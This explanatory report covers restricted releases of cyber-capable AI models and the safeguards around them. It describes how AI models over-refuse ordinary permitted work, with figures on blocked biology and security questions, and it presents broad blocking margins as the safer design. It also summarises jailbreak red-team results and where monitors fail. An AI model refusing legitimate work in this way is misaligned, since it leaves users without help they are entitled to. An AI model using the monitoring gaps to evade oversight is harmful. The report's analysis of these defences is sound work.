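Anthropic committed up to 25 times as much in credits for running Mythos Preview as it donated to open-source groups, but the shortage turned out to be of people to check and repair flaws. The credits help somewhat with repair, since many partners now use the model to write patches. By June, Anthropic said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

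### Could cheaper models already find the same flaws?

How long a limited release keeps a capability out of wider reach depends on how far the restricted model is ahead of other models. Within days of the launch, Stanislav Fort, founder of the security startup AISLE, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the lead was smaller than Anthropic implied. He isolated the relevant code from vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them with open weights. Each model got a single request, with some background and sometimes a hint, but no tools.

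One test used a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, in which the program copies data from the network into a space that is too small for it. All eight models spotted it, including the smallest, which used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, was much harder because it depends on how the program compares very large numbers. Only one model, GPT-OSS-120b, reconstructed the full chain of reasoning. Another, Qwen3 32B, wrongly called the code robust.

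Fort also tested whether the models could recognise safe code. He gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD function three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs they reported a vulnerability that was no longer there. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. A maintainer who relied on the other models would face many false alarms.

Critics objected mainly to the way Fort had isolated the code. The essay *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that the models received very detailed context, including which parts of the code to look at. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw when the real task is to find it in a haystack. Fort accepted that his results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve if they searched fully autonomously. He replied that a well-designed system around the model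 can narrow the search in the same way, and that Anthropic uses such a system too.

Writing a working attack is a separate task. Mythos Preview's FreeBSD exploit had to deliver more data than the flaw allowed at once, so the model split the data across 15 requests. None of the small models proposed this. Several proposed other solutions, which Fort did not test.

AISLE builds its own system for finding and repairing flaws, so Fort's conclusion that the surrounding system matters more than the model also suits his business. His experiment does show that much of the analysis was available in April to anyone who knew where to look, but not that small models could search an entire operating system unaided or build the attacks. Anthropic's lead was therefore probably shortest in spotting flaws and longest in exploiting them, which is what worries people most about attackers.

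### How long the lead lasted

On 30 April, just over three weeks after the Glasswing announcement, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the first rival to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Summarising the results, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, said that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos and already generally available. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards.

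AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with built-in weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 and also solved a second range that no model had solved before, so Anthropic kept a small advantage.

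This did not end the defenders' head start, because an attacker would still have had to bypass the safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5. Open-weight models are the more important test, since users can remove the safeguards.

In July AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). It tested models on 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer attacks in its ranges. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, matched the best closed models from February on the short tasks, but only matched a model from the previous November on the longer attacks. AISI considered the range results weaker evidence because it had few ranges. It also cautioned that the estimate could not be used to predict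 when open models would match the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Another test that month suggested that the jump would be hard to match. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how far Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could get in attacking 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the strongest models reached the most severe outcome, running code of their choice, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. Kimi K3 did complete "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts.

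Moonshot closed most of that gap with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October before publishing the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they performed about equally on three new ranges with stronger defences, although neither completed the hardest. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. Each successful attack cost about $42 to run, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

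| Milestone | Time since the Glasswing announcement |
|---|---|
| AISI finds a rival public model, with safeguards, comparable to Mythos Preview | About three weeks |
| An open-weight model completes "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts | Three and a half months |
| Anyone can download a model comparable to Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges | About seven months |

Seven months is close to the six in the illustrative case, so we can compare the two. By early November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. Thousands of reported flaws therefore had no known patch when a comparable model became available without effective safeguards. The partners may have done far better with their own products, as Mozilla did with Firefox, but they have not published figures that would show this.

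The comparison is somewhat unfair to the defenders, because their tools also improved. By the time anyone could download a model that matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's partners had the newer Mythos 5.1. AISI found that the gap between closed and open models had broadly held, so each new closed model gives defenders a lead of several months over open-weight models. But each new model may also find more flaws, and repair teams have not yet fixed the old ones, so these leads help only if repairs speed up.

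Anthropic never expected a short list of partners to be enough. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, the company wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Widening access would help more defenders repair their code, but it would also give intruders more ways to obtain the tools.

### When access or information leaks

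The lead can end early if an outsider gets into the restricted model, as happened when unauthorised people gained access to Mythos through a vendor. Vetting the partners is not enough to prevent such a breach, because their contractors and suppliers may hold working logins or connect to the same systems. Glasswing's members could reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own service or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and each operator has to keep its route secure.

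This kind of leak is much less damaging than a theft of the weights, because the developer can close the account once it notices the intrusion. But a few days of access could be enough for an intruder to find a valuable flaw, and they would still know about it after the account was closed.

Information about a flaw can also leak before the flaw is fixed, however well the developer guards the model. This risk grows with the number of confirmed but unpatched flaws, since several people have to keep each one secret. Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its patch, by comparing the old and new versions of the program.

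In October 2026 this became a problem for much of the web. Security researchers had used models from OpenAI and Google to audit PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, and had reported two critical flaws to its developers. The developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the repairs. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

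By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, as SC Media UK noted in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Defenders seem to have stayed ahead of attackers early on, partly by taking sites offline or restricting them, which has its own drawbacks.

Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos could not have prevented any of this, because the researchers found the flaws with other companies' models. Once news of the flaws spread, website operators had days to install the fixes, rather than the months before attackers obtained a comparable model. Only operators that already had the staff and procedures to update quickly could meet that deadline.

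## Can safeguards make a wide release safe?

When a model is widely available, an attacker can sign up like anyone else, so the developer has to stop dangerous use as it happens. Anthropic has published detailed evidence on its attempt to do this with Claude Fable 5, which differs from the restricted Mythos 5 only in its safeguards.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user of the Claude app uploads part of a program and asks Fable 5 to write an exploit for a flaw in it. As the model processes the request, a small detector called a probe examines its activations, the numbers the model computes internally. The probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a classifier, a separate language model trained for this. The system uses both results to determine whether to block the exchange, according to Anthropic's system card for the model.

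In this case the system should block the request. The app then sends it to the fallback model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and shows the user which model is answering. By default, customers who use Fable 5 through the API get a refusal and the reason for it, but they can choose to have the fallback answer instead.

The checks continue throughout a long task. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. They may therefore interrupt a job only after the user has some preliminary results.

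An attacker diverted to Opus 4.8 still gets whatever help that model will give. Anthropic aims for Fable 5 to offer an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8, which was already on sale. In a test on known flaws in an old version of Firefox, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

If the classifiers miss a request, Fable 5 may still decline it, because Anthropic also trained the model to refuse dangerous work. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another check, which runs after each answer. An added instruction prompts the model to assess whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. Since June, the check has exposed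 large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

Finally, Anthropic stores prompts and answers for 30 days so it can look for new kinds of attack and for patterns that show up only across multiple requests.

### Which requests Fable 5 blocks

Besides its classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, Fable 5 has one for work on building frontier AI models, which Anthropic at first limited without telling users. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

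| Category | Examples | Treatment at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Listing the services a public system offers, finding flaws that other tools already find | Block a large share |
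| Benign | Secure coding, repairing known flaws, investigating a break-in | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

High-risk dual use includes much of security professionals' daily work. A classifier can't check who is asking or whether they have permission, so Anthropic blocks the whole category for everyone except users it has vetted.

Anthropic knowingly blocks some harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and the margin is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, many of which unlock only one narrow behaviour. A user who gets slightly past the classifier will usually reach something in the margin, such as routine defensive work, and still be blocked from using the model to write an attack.

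In biology, the margin initially covered almost the whole subject. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It no longer trusted this to be enough for Fable 5, partly because the model had become useful in real research and partly because well-funded groups might use it for very dangerous projects. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives examples of how similar harmful and beneficial work can be. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic parts of snake venom.

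### Why use several layers?

Every layer makes mistakes, and a second one can catch what the first misses. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of dangerous requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1% of dangerous requests get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three miss the same requests, 10% still get through. The benefit therefore depends on how differently the layers work. The probe reads the model's internal state, the classifier reads the conversation, and later analysis compares many conversations. Self-assessment is less independent, because a prompt that misleads the model into answering might also mislead it about how safe the answer was.

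When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. Its goal was to make the remaining ones "sufficiently slow and costly" that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts.

This is a reasonable goal for a hosted model, because the developer can change the safeguards after an attack. After Amazon researchers reported the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

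The approach works only if Anthropic finds out about a jailbreak in time. A criminal who discovers one has a strong reason to keep it secret and use it sparingly. Paying outsiders to report jailbreaks and monitoring after the fact both help, but a single successful session could still give an attacker something valuable before Anthropic notices.

### What testers found

According to the launch announcement, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, and found no universal jailbreak. The system card shows that most of this effort went into attacking Opus 4.8 behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's. The table below covers this bug bounty and the main outside tests of the 5 and 5.1 models.

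| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, and sometimes several steps of a longer attack |
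| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days on one jailbreak, about five more seeking a universal one | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing usable in an attack |
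| Gray Swan | Fable 5.1 | Automated attacks on 200 harmful or dual-use questions | Useful answers to two, both dual use |

Anthropic gave the bounty participants realistic attack tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. So if participants failed, the safeguards had probably stopped them, rather than the model lacking the skill.

But the competition was easier on the safeguards than a real attack would be. Participants had no API access, so they could not heavily automate their attempts. The private competition's short length and Anthropic's screening of participants also limited the number of attempts. Even if all 2,000 submissions had been independent tries at the same task, no successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.15%, or about one success in 670 tries.

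AISI's test is stronger evidence, because a skilled team tested the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards with manual and automated methods. Within hours, the team had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably to complete a long attack. AISI was still improving the jailbreak when Fable 5 went on sale.

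AISI cautioned that the time it took did not measure the safeguards' strength, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks. Still, such rapid progress suggests that "several days" was a realistic estimate, with little margin, of how long the safeguards would hold against experts. Another outside partner, which Anthropic did not name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and got no harmful answers to single requests. Fable 5 therefore seems well protected against someone who copies a known jailbreak, but much less protected against a specialist team that develops its own.

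Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 that lacked the usual training to refuse. The attacker had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short hacking task. It succeeded on 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, each with its normal safeguards, but only 5% against Fable 5. Many of the tasks were simple, so the successes against Fable 5 probably matter less than successes on realistic attacks would.

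Fable 5.1 was about as resistant as Fable 5 when Anthropic repeated this test with a revised set of tasks. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1, but none produced a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. After reviewing the transcripts, Anthropic said it expected weaker models to produce comparable results without Fable's help.

Overall, Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The term comes from a scale the company is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives an attacker abilities well beyond existing tools, works on many kinds of task, takes little effort to turn into an attack and is easy to find out about. Such a scale helps a company decide what to fix first. But a jailbreak that a capable group keeps secret scores low on the last criterion, even though that group may be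 the most worrying. Reviewers can raise the score in such cases, but Anthropic decides whether to do so.

These tests are fairly strong evidence that ordinary criminals would need either unusual skill or a jailbreak that someone else had made public to get past the safeguards. They are much weaker evidence about a state agency that could assign a team to the problem for months, because no outside test in the table lasted nearly that long. They also provide less evidence about biology, because the bounties and outside tests above were mainly about cybersecurity.

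### What the safeguards cost honest users

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, but the rate varies widely between users, because most people rarely ask about biology or security, while some work entirely in those fields. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi considered Fable 5 obviously the best model available, but called the range of biology questions it diverted "sometimes comically" broad.

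Independent testers found much higher rates in technical subjects, according to the newsletter article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Fable 5 refused about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks. Vals AI, another testing firm, reported that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

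Vals AI scored the model twice, once with the fallback's answers included and once with every refusal counted as a failure:

| Test by Vals AI | With fallback answers | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. The difference of about 38 percentage points comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. Someone asking these questions in the Claude app would therefore have noticed little except the message that another model was answering. A developer using the API without the fallback would have received no answer.

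The fallback is a worse substitute when the work needs Fable 5's full ability. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, but the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted some or all of the work to Opus 4.8. This comparison is rough because the diverted tasks may have been harder.

Judging what these users lost also requires a comparison with a delayed release, because Anthropic was not prepared to sell an unrestricted Fable 5. If Anthropic had waited until the classifiers were more precise, everyone would have kept using Opus 4.8 for everything. Compared with that, a biologist lost little, since the diverted questions went to the model they would have used anyway, and they could still use Fable 5 for other work. The loss becomes more serious if the broad safeguards stay in place for years, or if a competitor offers an equally capable model with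 fewer interruptions.

### Why most flagged users are honest

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag honest people if attackers are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Fable 5 handles one million sessions, of which 100 are malicious, and that its safeguards catch 99% of the malicious sessions and mistakenly flag 4% of the honest ones. They would flag 99 malicious sessions and about 40,000 honest ones.

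| | Honest sessions | Malicious sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 999,900 | 100 |
| Flagged | 39,996 | 99 |
| Not flagged | 959,904 | 1 |

The safeguards divert about 40,000 honest sessions to stop 99 malicious ones, so only about one flagged session in 405 is malicious. If the developer closed every flagged account, it would expel roughly 400 honest customers for each attacker. A fallback is much better because an honest user who is wrongly flagged still gets an answer, only a somewhat weaker one.

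Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 99 sessions would have done. If each diversion costs an honest user the equivalent of $1, stopping one malicious session costs about $400. That is worth spending if the session would have led to an attack on a hospital, but not if the attacker could have got the same help from a search engine. Anthropic accepted far more mistaken flags for biological weapons because the possible harm is so large.

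The one malicious session that gets through also understates the risk, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can notice repeated failures and close the account. But because repeated attempts can still raise the chance of success, a developer has to look at series of requests as well as judging each one separately.

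Zhang and colleagues give real figures for such a layer. On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of those with high priority for review, with a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, the honest sessions in the example would still produce about 10,000 false alarms, far too many for people to read closely, which is why the priority ratings matter. The 78% and 94% measure agreement with another classifier, so they do not show how many attackers both systems missed.

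### Narrowing the biology classifier

A developer can reduce false alarms by setting the classifier to flag fewer requests, but then more of the dangerous ones get through. It can instead make the classifier better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, but that takes time. According to Anthropic, doing this work for biology before selling Fable 5 would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so the company did it afterwards.

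Anthropic gives its classifiers a constitution, a set of written rules about what to block and allow. It rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It introduced the new version on 7 August and reported that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in its tests.

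In the illustrative case, the same reduction across all subjects would cut the number of diverted honest sessions from about 40,000 to 6,000. About one in 62 flagged sessions would then be malicious, if the classifier still caught 99 of the malicious sessions. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier still generally responded to harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement has no figure for the dangerous requests the classifier misses.

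The change most helped doctors, nurses, and people asking Fable 5 to explain a laboratory result, discuss symptoms or help with a biology course. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The people who could do the most good with its biological abilities therefore gained very little.

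Anthropic then relaxed the cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1, which it released on 1 September. Users could now have the model search for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write a program, but still not in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. This rule roughly separates owners from attackers, since owners normally have the source code and attackers often do not. It works badly for open-source software, whose source code anyone can read, and it excludes defenders who need to examine a product they have bought.

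Axios reported that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1, and it reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. The medical and biology figure probably reflects the same improvement made in August, because Anthropic kept Fable 5's biology safeguards for the new model. Fable 5.1 still flagged harmless requests more often than the less capable Opus 5.

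Anthropic also had commercial reasons to make these changes. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Such complaints press a developer to fix false alarms quickly. Customers rarely see missed attacks, so those create much less day-to-day pressure, and a developer could easily loosen its safeguards too far as a result.

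### The conflict over stored data

Anthropic's 30-day storage rule took effect with Fable 5 on 9 June and applies to every model of its class, including Fable 5.2. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only when the company's systems compare many requests. One user may send hundreds of slightly different prompts, hoping that one works. A spying or extortion campaign may be spread over many sessions that each look harmless.

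The rule affected organisations that had negotiated zero data retention, since Anthropic already stored most users' conversations. Anthropic promised these organisations that it would not train models on the stored data and that its staff could not read it by default. A small group of approved reviewers may open a conversation in cases such as an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. The system deletes the data after 30 days, except in rare cases involving a flag or a legal duty to keep it.

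The promise was not enough for some customers. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because Anthropic would then have held a copy of the secret test questions. Banks, law firms and healthcare companies have a broader problem, because legal rules may restrict who can see their information, and they may have to notify clients and rewrite contracts before another company can store it.

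The dispute is difficult because both sides have a good security argument. A customer's data is less likely to leak if the supplier keeps no copy of it. But thieves steal companies' login details, and a supplier that stores no data may not notice that someone else is using the account.

Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced alongside Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage, under encryption keys the customer controls. Anthropic's automated systems examine recent activity there for signs of serious misuse or stolen logins. They send any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the data. More than 100 customers, including large banks, helped with the design. Anthropic charges nothing for the service,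 but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Both companies thus concluded that they could stop holding the records but still needed to be able to monitor them.

The arrangement protects confidentiality well, but it transfers work and responsibility to the customer. The customer now has to assign people to review the warnings, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A large bank already has a team for this, but a small company may leave warnings unread. A customer that misuses the model would itself receive the warnings about its conduct. If attackers use stolen accounts at several companies, each company's investigators see only the part of the campaign that affects their company.

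Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases during the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. The system was still not available when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, and eligible security customers who already had zero data retention could keep it for that model too. The immediate checks still apply to these customers, but Anthropic has no stored history to search for an attack spread over many requests. This matters more for Mythos 5.2 than for Fable because Mythos has fewer safeguards.

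### What safeguards cannot do once weights are public

Almost all of these protections depend on Anthropic running the model. The probe, the classifier, the fallback and the stored records are separate from the weights, so someone with a copy of the weights would only have to remove the trained refusals.

Theft of the weights would undo the safeguards on a closed model. Anthropic wrote in the system card that a highly sophisticated state group could have a significant chance of gaining unrestricted access to Mythos 5's biological abilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not think such groups were currently making this a priority. Better classifiers would not reduce this risk, which depends on the security of Anthropic's computers.

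Distillation can have a similar effect without a theft, if a competitor releases the copied abilities with no safeguards. Anthropic has a classifier to detect distillation, but detection is difficult because each request may be an ordinary question and only the overall pattern reveals the purpose.

Safeguards on one company's model also lose much of their value when another company releases a comparable model without them. Anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro from November, so an attacker who wanted hacking help at about the level of Mythos 5 no longer had to defeat Fable 5's classifiers, but those classifiers still inconvenienced honest users.

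Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks takes this into account by measuring what an attacker gains over existing tools. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. Likewise, the classifiers on Fable 5.2 protect against hacking only to the extent that it can do things the best downloadable model cannot. As open models improve, Anthropic can stop blocking the abilities they already provide, but must keep making new safeguards for abilities those models lack.

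## Can checking users, or selling only the results, give a middle way?

Safeguards on a public model block or allow the same request whether it comes from an attacker or a defender, and limiting access to a short list of partners leaves out most defenders. A developer can try to avoid both problems by checking users before relaxing the safeguards (trusted access) or by selling only the model's finished work, such as a patch (output-only access).

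Professional testers wanted a middle way by April 2026, when Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described running into Claude's new safeguards. In its cybersecurity plan from that spring, OpenAI argued for "controlled acceleration". According to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*, OpenAI rejected both unrestricted release and limiting the strongest abilities to a few selected organisations.

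### How OpenAI checks its users

An individual who applies for Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. Before OpenAI checks applicants' identity, they must register two secure sign-in methods, including at least one physical security key, a small device used to sign in. OpenAI then turns off sign-in by password and by codes sent to a phone or email address, so a thief can't get in with a stolen password. Passing the identity check that follows does not guarantee approval.

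Organisations apply through an administrator. OpenAI may ask about their security capabilities and planned defensive work, and a large contract does not guarantee approval. Even after approval, the usual safeguards stay on by default. An administrator chooses which employees or software projects get reduced safeguards, and in OpenAI's Codex app the user also has to switch to them.

Daybreak Red, which is for organisations, permits more but requires separate approval with stronger verification. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a tool that bypasses the password store on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's cookies, small files that can keep a person logged in to websites. GPT-5.6 Sol refuses, with or without Blue, and so does the older GPT-5.5-Cyber. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, answers the request.

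Security testers could use this tool to learn what an intruder on an employee's laptop could steal, but intruders could also use it for the theft itself. In May, OpenAI said it would keep blocking credential theft for approved users. With GPT-5.6-Cyber, the company relies much more on approving the right people.

For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list.

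OpenAI is more cautious where it can't see how people use a model. In April it warned that customers with zero data retention might face limits on permissive models. It was particularly concerned about customers who use its models through another company's platform, because it may know less about the user and the purpose. Yet by August it was offering both Daybreak tiers through Amazon's cloud, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026). Daybreak approval still does not include zero data retention, and API customers who have it must set up a separate system, Private Safety Processing, before using GPT-6 Cyber.

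In April, OpenAI hoped to reach thousands of people, but its current rules do not give the number who have enrolled. Cost may also keep some defenders out. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services.

### Anthropic asks for a track record

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program originally reduced the safeguards only on the Opus and Sonnet models, which are less capable than Mythos. Since October it has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

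| Tier | Who may apply | Main work it allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Assessing vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to break-ins, checking patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development, advanced vulnerability research |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Assessing and confirming vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to break-ins |
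| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development, building attack tools |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks |

Individuals applying for Defense Access show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their registration details. Red Team Access also requires evidence of past work. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a security firm can offer a recent credit for a published vulnerability or a recognised testing accreditation. A smaller firm without either can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, advertises testing services, employs two certified testers and has recently worked for a client. Anthropic reviews every application for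 Specialized Access together with the US government.

These criteria are close to the objective checks OpenAI called for in April, and more concrete than OpenAI's published criteria. But meeting them does not guarantee approval, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusal that an applicant may be unable to change, such as the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. This discretion helps explain why Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new source of power.

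Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2 as available to vetted organisations, but individuals can also get it through the Defense Access programme, which accepts independent researchers and open-source maintainers. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for individual applicants. An independent researcher can therefore now get more security help from Anthropic's strongest model than from OpenAI's, the reverse of what the companies' positions in April suggested.

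Anthropic's data storage rule also applies to organisations in the programme, unless they already have an exemption. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, does not yet support human review of automated warnings, so Anthropic admits only exempt organisations through Bedrock. As a result, it has the least information about these users.

### Biology programmes check the institution

Approval for cybersecurity work does not give users access to biology capabilities. In August, biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. Anthropic had just enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it was working on with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models. The programme was still by invitation only in September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude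 Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, researchers could apply.

OpenAI, which has a specialised biology model called GPT-Rosalind, also vets researchers through their institutions. Its *Trusted access for biology research* requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on behalf of the proposed users, and their research must fit the institution's mission. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls before giving them a less restricted service.

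Checking a user's institution probably works better in biology than in computing. Dangerous laboratory work usually needs equipment, regulated materials and colleagues, so a university or drug company has some chance of noticing it, whereas a programmer can attack a remote system from a laptop without an employer knowing. Even in biology, a respected institution can employ someone with bad intentions, and scientists outside large institutions will find it harder to qualify for access.

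### Identity does not prove intent

A passport check shows who someone is, but not whether they have permission to attack the system they name in a request. OpenAI asks for legal attestations, and Anthropic requires in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance, but a dishonest applicant could lie in either case.

A verified identity still makes misuse riskier for the user, because the AI company can close the account and may be able to tell investigators who held it. This should deter a security professional with a career to lose. It is a much weaker deterrent to a state agency that can set up a real company, hire certified testers and do legitimate work for a year.

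Suppose 10,000 honest defenders and 100 attackers apply for access, and the check rejects 5% of the defenders and 90% of the attackers. It then admits 9,500 defenders and 10 attackers. If attackers take over one in every 1,000 of the defenders' accounts, about 10 more of them get access. Even a perfect identity check would stop only about half of these 20 attackers, so in this example the security of approved accounts matters as much as the check.

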